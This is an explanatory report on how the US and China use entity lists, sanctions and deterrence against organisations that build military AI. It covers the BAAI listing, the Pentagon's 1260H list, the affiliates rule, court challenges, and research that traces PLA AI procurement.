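# Sanctions and deterrence aimed at organisations that build military AI

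## What it means to aim sanctions or deterrence at an organisation

A government that wants to slow another country's military use of artificial intelligence can act against the organisations that build the systems. It names a company, research institute or university in a public document, which restricts that organisation's trade, finance or government contracts. Officials call this a listing or designation. Military AI here means any AI system that an armed force uses or pays for, from software that sorts drone footage to models that help staff officers plan operations. Most of the public record concerns United States measures against Chinese organisations, although China also lists American firms.

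On 25 March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) to its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. BAAI is a non-profit institute that develops large AI models and publishes many of them. The Bureau's rule, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), states that BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization", and had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. The rule does not name a military customer or a particular model.

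From that day, anyone who wanted to send BAAI an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules for exports with possible military uses, needed a licence. The Bureau would presume that it should refuse any application. The requirement covers every item under those regulations, from ordinary office computers to advanced processors. It also covers some goods made outside the United States if they depend on American technology, so a server maker in Taiwan could break American law by supplying BAAI without a licence. Other dealings stayed lawful, including Americans' use of the models that BAAI had published. The listing also did not freeze BAAI's money, as being put on the Treasury's separate SDN List would have.

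BAAI immediately called the decision wrong and "without any factual basis", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, reported the institute's own count of its open work: about 200 models, nearly 100 datasets and more than 600 million downloads. These figures do not disprove the charge, because an institute can publish most of its work and do the rest for an army, and an army can also download a public model. But the Bureau published no evidence with its charge, and an outsider cannot tell from the two statements which is right.

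### Countries, goods and names

The Bureau could have acted more broadly. A government can restrict trade with a whole country, or restrict a class of goods regardless of the buyer. Governments have done both for longer than they have listed AI laboratories.

The embargo on Iraq in the 1990s did the most to discredit comprehensive (country-wide) sanctions. *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (Drezner, 2011) reports that it cut Iraq's economic output roughly in half, and cites an estimate of between 100,000 and 227,000 excess deaths among young children from August 1991 to March 1998. Saddam Hussein stayed in power and continued to obstruct weapons inspectors. According to United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017), the UN Security Council has imposed no comprehensive sanctions since 1994 and has relied on targeted ones, which restrict particular people, organisations, sectors or regions.

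When a control applies to a class of goods, an exporter can tell from the product and its destination whether a sale needs a licence. This works well for missile engines but badly for graphics processors, which hospitals and weapons laboratories may both want. Governments have therefore added controls that depend on the buyer or the purpose. The Wisconsin Project's *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment* describes how the United States did this. From 2007, certain items that otherwise needed no licence for China did need one if the buyer meant them for military use. In April 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security widened its definition of military use and began restricting sales to military users regardless of the intended use. A restriction based on who receives the item is called an end-user control. The Entity List is an end-user control that names the restricted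 recipients.

Sanctioning a named organisation rather than a whole country is meant to spare the general population, and the Fourth Freedom Forum's *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions* claims that no targeted UN measure caused serious humanitarian harm. Naming the organisation also leaves the rest of the trading relationship alone, which matters a lot when the other country is China. Unlike a tariff schedule, a sanctions list shows everyone in the field who is being targeted and roughly why.

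The first two advantages are less secure than they look. United Nations University points out that banks and firms that cannot tell whether a deal might benefit a sanctioned party often refuse all business with the country concerned, so a narrow measure can affect the whole country. Drezner adds that targeted sanctions solved a political problem for the governments imposing them, because Washington and London could keep using sanctions while Russia, China and France kept their trade, but that there was no systematic evidence that they got better results from the target. His finding applies only partly to AI laboratories. He was reviewing measures meant to hurt a ruler's wealthy supporters until they pressed the ruler to give way, whereas a listing like BAAI's directly targets the organisation that does the work.

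### Coerce, constrain, signal

Whether a listing works depends on what the government wanted from it. Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* separates three purposes. Coercion aims to make the target change its behaviour. Constraint aims to reduce what the target can do, whatever it would prefer, by raising its costs or forcing it to use worse suppliers and slower methods. Signalling aims to state a norm, or to warn the target and anyone tempted to imitate it. One measure can serve all three purposes, and the paper argues that success at each should be judged separately. For example, on Drezner's account, the embargo on Iraq failed for years to make Saddam cooperate but was quite effective at denying him weapons of mass destruction.

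BAAI's listing makes more sense as constraint than as coercion. The Bureau gave a reason for the restriction but set no condition for lifting it, and BAAI could hardly announce that it had stopped doing something it denies doing. Training large models takes advanced chips, and a presumption of denial for licence applications is a way to keep BAAI from getting them.

BAAI's listing was also plainly a signal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) announced it together with about 80 others, several of them for hypersonic weapons or Iranian drones, and quoted the under secretary in charge as saying that the listings sent a "clear, resounding message". But Biersteker and van Bergeijk think a sanction communicates a norm best when it also costs the sender something, and losing one non-profit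 customer can't have cost American exporters much. They also note that sanctions rarely shame a target that rejects the norm, though its neighbours may still shun it. For a research institute, the equivalent of neighbours would be foreign universities, conference organisers and suppliers.

Some lists do little except signal. The Pentagon keeps a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States, known as the 1260H list after the section of the law that requires it. AP's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (2026) puts it at 188 entities after the June 2026 update, which added the technology groups Alibaba and Baidu and the robot maker Unitree. Companies on the list cannot win US defence contracts, but few of them were likely to win any. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list*, describes it as a warning to investors and a possible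 precursor to tighter restrictions. Even so, the drone maker DJI, on the list since 2022, remained popular with American consumers, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military*.

### Punishment and denial

Sanctions usually respond to something that has already happened, while deterrence tries to persuade someone not to do something in the first place. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty if they do it. Deterrence by denial makes the attempt look too unlikely to succeed to be worth starting.

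Take a university laboratory that is weighing a contract with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Let *B* be what the contract is worth to the laboratory if the project succeeds, *p* the chance that it succeeds, *L* the loss the laboratory would suffer from a listing, and *q* the chance that a listing follows. On the crudest account the laboratory signs if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *L*.

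Punishment raises the right-hand side. If the laboratory depends on American equipment and foreign partners for its civilian research, *L* is large, and seeing what happened to BAAI may raise its estimate of *q*. Denial lowers the left-hand side. If the laboratory expects to lose chips that the project needs, *p* falls, and the contract is worth less even to people who don't care about their standing abroad.

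A single listing can work as both punishment and denial, because the same refused licence hurts the laboratory's civilian work and deprives its military project of supplies. Scholars of deterrence have trouble separating the two for much the same reason, and *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* treats their overlap as a source of conceptual ambiguity. The distinction is still useful. A weapons institute with no foreign partners or civilian customers has an *L* close to zero, so only denial can affect it. A commercial AI company with customers around the world has much to lose, and may well reconsider its military work long before anyone cuts off its chips.

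### Who builds military AI

The kind of organisation a government is dealing with matters. The armed forces and their institutes create the demand for military AI. They decide what a system must do, pay for it, and hold the data from exercises and operations. In China, according to the Wisconsin Project, the Equipment Development Department manages procurement and research for the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Specialised institutes do the weapons science. One of these, the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, designs and tests the country's nuclear weapons and was among the first organisations on the Entity List in the late 1990s.

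State-owned defence companies build the machines that the software goes into. The Aviation Industry Corporation of China, for example, makes fighters, missiles and drones. Universities contribute research and trained people. Chinese state programmes have paid for university work in automation and information technology since the late 1980s, and the agency that then ran the defence industry signed agreements with major universities to fund their defence subjects and laboratories.

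Private contractors sell finished equipment. Huawei belonged to a generation of private Chinese firms that began supplying the PLA with communications technology, and the American counterparts include small drone makers. In June 2026, China's commerce ministry added two of these, Red Cat Holdings and Teal Drones, to its export control list along with eight other American entities. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports terms similar to the American ones. Chinese exporters may not supply the ten with goods that have both civilian and military uses, and no one in any country may transfer such goods to them if they were made in China. The ministry described the step as a response to the Pentagon's new list.

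Developers of general AI models are the newest targets. Their models can read, write and program, and a military user can adapt them to sort intelligence reports or draft plans. These developers include BAAI and Zhipu, a Chinese company that develops large language models. The Federal Register (2025) records Zhipu's listing in January 2025, two months before BAAI's. The notice lists ten companies in the group on the ground that they advance China's military modernisation through "the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". On that wording, the research itself is the reason for the listing, and the notice does not tie it to any weapon.

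The last group is suppliers of compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models. The rule that listed BAAI also listed six subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese server and cloud company, for helping to develop supercomputers for military use. It listed four other companies for their part in China's largest supercomputers. All four had provided manufacturing capacity to Sugon, a server maker already on the list. Customers can rent computing power across borders, so the search for suppliers has moved abroad. Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reported that in November 2026 the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a cloud company, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The department cited a risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorised users. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted any, and Global Times'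 *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* points out that the rule did not specify any violation by the company.

These types shade into one another, in China partly by design. Much of AI is dual-use, which is to say that it has both civilian and military uses: the vision software that steers a delivery drone around a tree can steer an armed one. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. Xi Jinping made it a national priority in 2015 and in 2017 set up a commission under his own chairmanship to carry it out. Its main aim, on the Wisconsin Project's reading, is to give the PLA a stock of domestic suppliers of advanced and dual-use equipment. The traffic runs the other way too, since about half of the Chinese defence industry's revenue comes from civilian business. American officials take the policy as a reason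 to look well beyond arms makers. But it also lets them name a company on thin connections. AP reports that the Pentagon's ground for naming Alibaba was its affiliation with the ministry in charge of industrial policy, which is a long way from showing that Alibaba built anything for the PLA. (A federal judge blocked certain Pentagon restrictions on Alibaba in late October 2026, according to a Reuters report that Global Times cites.)

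### From a name to a decision

A listing slows military AI only if several steps succeed in order. The government has to identify an organisation that does the work and list it on a ground that satisfies the government's own law. The listing has to deprive the organisation of something it needs or values. The government, with any allies it can find, then has to stop the organisation from getting the same goods through somebody else. Finally, the listing has to change somebody's decision, so that the organisation drops a military contract, another organisation turns one down, or the military shrinks a project it can no longer equip.

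One weak link greatly reduces the chance that the whole chain holds. If each of the five steps had a four-in-five chance of holding, and the chances were independent, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are invented, and real links can hold partly, so that a project runs a year late instead of stopping. Still, the arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about any argument that rests on one link, such as the number of names on a list.

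In BAAI's case, only the listing is undisputed. BAAI contests the identification, and neither side has published an estimate of the cost or said whether restricted chips still reach the institute. Cheng reports that BAAI responded to the listing by pledging to continue its research.

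## How a government puts an organisation on a list

The Commerce Department could add the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) to the Entity List without a hearing or a judge's approval, because the list's rules require neither. Other lists have different criteria, consequences and procedures for removal. These details determine how much an outsider can infer from a listing about an organisation's military work, and whether the organisation could get off the list by giving that work up.

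### From a proposal to a published name

The End-User Review Committee chooses the names on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, the State, Defense and Energy departments are the other regular members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the regulation as it stood in August 2026, sets out the procedure. Any member agency can propose a name by sending it to the chair, who circulates it to the others. The committee must vote within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait. Adding a name takes a majority, which is three votes when only the four regular members take part.

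An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. Disputes between agencies over individual export licences follow the same steps.

According to PocketLaw's *Section 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. Officials therefore need facts they can state, but far less proof than a criminal court would require. They can list a laboratory that has never worked for an army if the facts point to a significant risk of future involvement in such activities.

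This general test does not mention armies or weapons. It is also older than the present concern with AI. Code of Federal Regulations (2014) has the same wording, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) had already issued a rule widening the reasons for adding a party. An Entity List entry therefore shows that several departments saw a security or foreign policy problem. To learn whether that problem was military AI, a reader has to check the reason published with the entry, which in BAAI's case was a sentence or two.

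The committee also decides how severe the listing will be, so two organisations on the same list can face quite different restrictions. It names the section of the regulations it relies on and, where that section leaves the terms open, sets the licence requirement, any exceptions, and the policy for reviewing applications. BAAI's terms were strict, with a presumption of refusal for every controlled item. Section 744.11 is milder in places, and under it officials consider some applications for telecommunications equipment below the 5G level case by case.

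Once the committee has decided, the Bureau drafts the change and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, without further review between departments. The committee can also inform a party individually by letter. A letter can stop a shipment as well as a public entry, but other laboratories get no warning because they never see it.

### Removal needs everyone's agreement

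The organisation has no part in the procedure until after it is listed, when it can write to the committee's chair to ask for removal. The 2008 rule made this right explicit. The chair passes the request to all the member agencies, which vote under the same timetable as before, but this time the vote must be unanimous, so a single department can keep a name on the list. An agency that favours removal can still appeal to the higher bodies, whose decisions don't have to be unanimous. The regulation doesn't allow the organisation an administrative appeal. The reply to its request must state the decision and say that it is final, but doesn't have to give reasons.

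The committee also reviews the whole list every year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It checks whether the grounds for each listing still apply, whether names and addresses are right, and whether to add or remove affiliates.

These rules suit a government that wants to constrain an organisation, because they make restrictions hard to lift. They are much less suited to pressing an organisation to change its behaviour. A laboratory that gave up its military contracts would have to persuade every department on the committee to remove it from the list, possibly without knowing which facts had led to its listing, so it would have little reason to expect a reward.

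### Seven lists and rules compared

Unlike the Entity List, the military end-user rule, which the same Bureau runs, also applies to buyers whom nobody has named. An exporter who knows that a Chinese customer is a military end user needs a licence for certain items. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police, intelligence agencies and any organisation whose functions are meant to support military uses. The Bureau publishes a list of some of them, but an exporter can't assume that the rule doesn't cover an unlisted customer.

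The Treasury's investment ban is based on Executive Order 14032 of June 2021. The European Union and British entries below refer to the lists those governments use against Russia's war effort, which also include Chinese suppliers.

| List or rule | Legal test | What it forbids | Who must obey | Way off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (US Commerce Department) | Reasonable cause to believe, on specific facts, that the organisation acts against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so | Supplying it with items under US export rules without a licence | Anyone in any country who handles those items | Written request; committee must agree unanimously |
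| Military end-user rule (US Commerce Department) | Buyer belongs to the armed forces, police or intelligence services, or its functions support military uses | Supplying it with certain items without a licence | Anyone in any country who handles those items | Same request for named organisations; unnamed ones have no entry to remove |
| 1260H list (Pentagon) | Ties to the PLA or certain Chinese state bodies, or a contribution to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion | Pentagon contracts; some contracts and funding from two other departments | Those departments and, through them, their contractors | Petition to the Pentagon; annual revision; lawsuit |
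| Chinese military-industrial companies list (US Treasury) | Work in China's defence or surveillance technology sector, or ownership or control links with a company that does such work | Buying or selling its publicly traded securities | US persons | Petition to the Treasury; lawsuit |
| SDN List (US Treasury) | Varies by sanctions programme, for example malicious cyber activity or weapons proliferation | Almost all dealings with the organisation or its property | US persons; foreigners who help may face penalties | Petition to the Treasury; lawsuit |
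| EU Russia lists | Support for Russia's war, or links with its defence sector | Dealing with frozen assets on one list; exports of sensitive technology on another | People and companies in the EU, and EU citizens and companies abroad | Request to the Council of the EU; action in the EU's General Court |
| UK sanctions list (Russia) | Reasonable grounds to suspect involvement in conduct that the regulations describe | Dealing with its assets or giving it funds | Anyone in the UK, and UK citizens and companies abroad | Request to the minister; then court review |

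A company can be on one of these lists without being subject to the restrictions of the others. The 1260H list, for example, does not stop American firms from selling chips to the companies on it.

### The Pentagon's list of June 2026

Congress requires the Pentagon to publish the 1260H list every year through 2030. The Pentagon withdrew one version in February 2026 and published another in June. The June edition added over twenty parent companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). The carmakers BYD and NIO joined Alibaba and Baidu among the 188 names.

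A company can qualify for the list through its connections or as a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. In 2024, Congress expanded the second category to include companies affiliated with the PLA or with the commission that supervises state-owned firms, and any company the Chinese government has named a "Single Champion", a title in its industrial policy. The same amendment required the Pentagon to publish its reason for listing each company.

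The legal effects of the list have grown as well. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or with one that it controls. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the ban for now covers direct purchases through a main contract or a subcontract. From 30 June 2027 it will also cover listed companies' products and services that the Pentagon buys through third parties. The Department of Homeland Security may not give a listed company contracts, grants or loans, and the Department of Energy has a similar bar on funding.

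The Pentagon also may not contract with a firm whose lobbyists work for a listed company, so an American arms maker would have to drop any lobbyist it shared with Alibaba. On 26 October a federal judge stopped the government from applying this rule to Alibaba's lobbyists. The order did only that, according to Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Alibaba is still on the list and is suing to get off it.

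Alibaba denies that it is a military company or part of any military-civil fusion strategy, and says the listing "casts a shadow over every US relationship the company maintains" (Global Times, *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). BYD, Baidu and the drug-research company WuXi AppTec have also called their listings baseless.

Beijing answered the June list with restrictions on ten American entities. It protested again the next month, when the Pentagon put some Chinese research institutions on a separate list. Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. move to sanction Chinese research institutions* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised to protect the institutions and to ensure a sound environment for scientific exchange. Gao Lingyun, a researcher at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, accused the Pentagon of a "list-first, evidence-later" approach, according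 to Tao (2026) in *US judge's halt to Pentagon's 'military company' label on WuXi AppTec*. Gao is not a neutral observer, but American judges have since found fault with the Pentagon on related grounds.

### Subsidiaries and the 50 per cent line

A listing means little if the organisation can order the same goods through a company it owns. The Treasury has long dealt with this through its 50 per cent rule. When people or organisations whose assets it has blocked together own half or more of a company, that company's assets are blocked too, even if its name appears nowhere. (The Treasury does not extend its investment ban in this way, so that ban covers only the companies it names.)

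The Commerce Department, by contrast, traditionally treated a subsidiary as a separate legal person, free to buy until the committee listed it by name, so the Bureau had to list six Inspur subsidiaries individually in 2025. On 29 September of that year the Bureau issued what lawyers call the affiliates rule. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025), the rule immediately extended the restrictions on Entity List and military end-user organisations to foreign companies at least half owned by them. It also covered companies owned by certain parties on the SDN List.

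The ownership calculation follows the Treasury's model. Holdings by different listed organisations are added together. In an example from National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, stakes of 30 and 20 per cent are enough to bring a company under the rule. The rule also applies down a chain of companies. Suppose a listed institute owns 60 per cent of company A, and A owns 50 per cent of company B. The institute's economic share of B is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent, but the rule still covers B because A counts as a restricted company and owns half of it.

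If A sold one per cent of B to an outsider, B would fall outside the rule even if A still appointed its directors, because control doesn't count. British and EU asset freezes also apply to companies that a listed party controls without owning a majority. A test of control is harder to evade, but also harder for an exporter to apply, because influence over a board, unlike a shareholding, is often not on record.

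The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau, after trade talks with China, suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. As that year was ending, the Bureau extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. It did not repeal or change the rule, and according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) the requirements will return after that date unless the Bureau acts again. The trade truce between the United States and China expires on the same date. Under the truce, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States agreed to suspend the rule and China agreed to suspend its export restrictions on rare earth minerals.

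For now, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese laboratory can generally buy what its parent can't, if no other control applies. The US government designed a remedy but gave it up, at least temporarily, in exchange for minerals, which a laboratory would notice when deciding how seriously to take a listing.

### The Linwei Ding sanctions

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected with Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. They were Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. According to the department's account in the Associated Press article *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), Ding had told people that his company could replicate Google's infrastructure for advanced AI. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in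 return for a stake. Ownership rules normally extend a restriction from a parent company to its subsidiaries, but in this case the sanctions extended from a small company to its investor.

The statute was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, according to UA.News' *China opposes US sanctions against five companies* and Report's *США ввели санкции против пяти структур, связанных с гражданином Китая* (2026), an Azerbaijani agency's account of the State Department's announcement. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the government first used the Act in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies, one of them a Russian firm known as Operation Zero. The Act requires the government to impose at least five penalties on a company, chosen from a set that includes blocking its property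 and putting it on the Entity List.

The State Department met this Act's test by finding that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023. It did not have to show that an army or the Chinese state wanted the technology. Prosecutors had struggled to show a link to the Chinese state in their case against Ding. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, but the judge threw out the espionage counts. The judge cited a lack of evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government, according to 72news.ru's *США ввели санкции против пяти китайских компаний из-за кражи секретов Google* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. The theft convictions stood, and the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

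China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The five companies do not belong in a count of sanctioned military AI developers, because the public case against them is about how Zhisuan got its technology.

### What the courts wanted as proof

Several Chinese companies have sued the Pentagon over its lists. In most of these cases, the judge applied the Administrative Procedure Act and reviewed whether the agency had followed the statute, had adequate evidence and explained its decision. A ruling for or against a company can therefore leave open whether it has military ties.

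The phone maker Xiaomi won its case first, in March 2021. The Pentagon had listed it under an older law, at a time when a listing also barred Americans from investing. It based the listing only on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and a state award for entrepreneurs given to the company's founder. Judge Rudolph Contreras read "affiliated with" in the statute as requiring common ownership or effective control, and found that these facts showed neither. Hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award, and any large electronics company would be investing in 5G and AI. He granted an injunction, and the Pentagon agreed to take Xiaomi off the list that May. That month he also granted an injunction to Luokung, a mapping-data company, based on the same reading of the statute.

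Section 1260H gives the Pentagon easier ways to list a company, as the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, showed in August 2026 in a case involving the drone maker DJI. The Pentagon had to make two findings to call DJI a military-civil fusion contributor, and *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) treats them separately.

The first was that DJI knowingly received Chinese government assistance through science and technology programmes that the military planning system had started. The Pentagon pointed out that China's economic planning commission, which has links to the country's military command, had recognised DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center. According to a news article, such centres enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI replied that being eligible for a benefit is not the same as receiving it, and its lawyers said it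 had never received any through this programme. The court sided with the Pentagon because it thought the inference from the article was reasonable, and the legal threshold, "substantial evidence", is not high.

The article put the number of these centres at 1,636. DJI argued that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell were centres too, that they also made products with military applications, and that the Pentagon had listed none of them. This argument also failed, partly because nothing in the record showed that the Pentagon had ever considered those companies.

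The second finding was that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon blacked out its entire explanation for this in the public version of its report. The trial judge upheld the finding in 2025, reasoning that DJI's drones have military uses regardless of what the company's policy forbids. According to DroneDJ, the appeals court held that a judge may not uphold an agency's decision for reasons the agency didn't give, and that the government's lawyers couldn't supply new reasons afterwards. It sent the question back to the lower court, which may now read the classified explanation. DJI stays on the list in the meantime.

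Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai on procedural grounds. Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars measure distance. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that a company is entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before the Pentagon makes a final decision, because a listing both damages the company's reputation and automatically shuts it out of certain federal contracts. DJI had also made a constitutional claim, but it lost only because it had argued that the stigma practically shut it out of its trade, which it could not show while saying that it still leads the world drone market. Hesai remains listed while the Pentagon gives it the evidence and a chance to respond.

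WuXi AppTec did better than either. It has nothing to do with AI, but its case shows what a judge can find when examining all of the Pentagon's evidence. On 7 August, Judge James Boasberg blocked the listing after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The Pentagon removed WuXi in November but reserved the right to relist it, according to the notice quoted in Zhang's *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (2026). The judge had already said that the Pentagon could relist the company if it explained its evidence accurately, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026).

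None of these judges required proof that a company had sold anything to the PLA. In 2021 the government failed to prove ownership or control. Under the current statute, assistance through a military-linked industrial programme can satisfy half of the test, but the courts have not yet publicly settled what satisfies the other half. BAAI could not have brought a case like WuXi's, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. An organisation on the Entity List can still argue that the government broke the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, but this is much harder than showing that the evidence was weak.

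### Are the criteria too vague?

Companies most often complain that nobody can tell in advance who qualifies for listing. This is largely true of the Entity List. Its standard, "contrary to the national security or foreign policy interests of the United States", could describe almost any advanced research in a rival country. The requirement of specific facts limits how officials reach a decision but does little to define which conduct is forbidden.

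The 1260H criteria are very broad, though many of them are fairly clear. A company knows, for example, whether Beijing has named it a Single Champion. In June 2026 the Pentagon justified DJI's listing by citing direct affiliations with China's industry ministry and the People's Armed Police, an indirect affiliation with the commission that supervises state-owned firms, state designations such as Single Champion, and a link to a military-civil fusion zone. Some of these might matter a great deal, but the entry doesn't show whether DJI has ever adapted a drone for the PLA, which is what someone interested in military AI would most want to know.

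The government argues that narrow tests and early warnings help guilty organisations avoid being listed. In Hesai's case, the Pentagon said that a company with advance notice could spin off assets, hide its owners or otherwise conceal its ties. The judges were not persuaded, because Hesai was publicly traded and had already been on the list. The general argument still has some force, because if only a signed PLA contract counted, a developer could stay off every list by selling through an intermediary. Much of the best evidence is also secret, and Congress has provided for judges to read it in private. The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep sources out of the Federal Register, but a poor reason to black out an entire explanation.

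Broad criteria also weaken the threat of being listed. In the earlier example, a university laboratory weighed a PLA contract against the loss *L* that a listing would cause. The laboratory should consider how much signing the contract raises its chance of being listed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 60 per cent if it signs and 50 per cent if it refuses, because it receives state research money either way. Refusing then saves it only a tenth of *L* on average. If the Pentagon listed only organisations that worked for the PLA, and caught them 60 per cent of the time, the list would be shorter and refusing would save the laboratory six times as much.

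## Finding out which organisations build military AI

A government that wants to list only the organisations that work for the PLA has to identify them first. Much of this information is public, because the PLA advertises for suppliers and announces who won. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have used these announcements to count the suppliers of Chinese military AI, and found well over a thousand. Most of the suppliers that won more than one contract were companies that report no state owner.

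### What the public records contain

When a PLA unit buys openly, it posts a request that describes what it wants, collects bids, and then posts an award that names the supplier, often with the price. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* puts the volume on one PLA platform at around 25,000 notices a day, very few of them about AI. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, point out that requests show what the military would like to have, while awards show what a supplier has agreed to provide.

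Requests still show what a military wants from its suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the PLA in 2023 and 2024. One sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to find American ships and submarines, or to produce deepfakes. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers think the PLA was so explicit because it wanted to attract companies that had never worked for it. The requests are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so anyone who wants to check a quotation has to ask CSET for the source.

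Once an analyst has a supplier's name, business registrations help to show who is behind it. They give the founding date, the address, the capital that shareholders have promised, and sometimes a parent company. Patents and research papers show what a laboratory works on and with whom. The Institute of Automation, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, holds patents on drone clustering and air combat algorithms. Cooperation agreements also show links, such as those Shanghai Jiao Tong University has signed with several state-owned makers of aircraft and warships. These are all weaker evidence than a contract, because two people can write a joint paper simply because they had the same supervisor, and many patents never become products.

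The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's China Defence Universities Tracker already provides some of the information needed to identify universities that build military AI. It rates more than 150 Chinese research institutions from low to very high risk according to their links with the military and security services.

According to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (QOSHE, 2026), a copy of an article from The Diplomat, Beijing has restricted overseas access to company registries, court records and academic databases. If it does the same with military procurement notices, researchers abroad will lose the best public method of finding suppliers.

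### What stays hidden

China already keeps much of its military procurement secret. Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 procurement records from April to November 2020, and the Chinese authorities had marked 16,294, about a quarter, as confidential or secret. The researchers could see little more than the titles of those records. They may well include more of the sensitive weapons work, in which case the public notices overrepresent routine purchases. Public tenders can also lead to later contracts that the PLA offers by invitation and never advertises. A notice names the company that signed the contract, but that company may have passed the difficult part on to a subcontractor.

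Intelligence services can fill some of these gaps. An intercepted message or a source inside a company might show what a secret contract covers, who really owns a supplier, or whether the software it delivered works. But a government often keeps such evidence secret, as the Pentagon did in DJI's case. The evidence can then help the government decide which organisations to list, but it won't help convince foreign suppliers and universities that the decision was right.

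### The Georgetown study of 2025

For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou compiled 2,857 AI contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They believe this is the largest public dataset of Chinese military AI contracts.

The researchers first searched a larger collection for Chinese terms such as "neural network", "target recognition" and "swarm". They then checked each candidate's project title for further keywords, and separately asked a language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, whether the purchase fitted the study's definition of AI-related. If both tests gave the same result, the researchers accepted it; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided. They used the same language model to extract the winner, the bidders and the price, and checked a sample by hand.

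The broad definition covered any notice that might involve AI software, hardware that might run or contain such software (such as drones and specialised chips), or the collection and labelling of data, but it excluded medical systems. A purchase of virtual-reality equipment could therefore count as much as a purchase of a targeting algorithm. The keywords for titles included common words such as "data", "server" and "analysis", so for many notices the language model's answer was the only effective filter.

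Of the 3,789 organisations that bid for these contracts, 1,560 won at least one. The researchers focused on the 338 that won two or more. When a subsidiary disclosed its parent, they credited the subsidiary's contracts to the parent, which reduced 439 names to 338. They sorted the organisations into state-owned companies, research institutions and what they call nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that report no state ownership.

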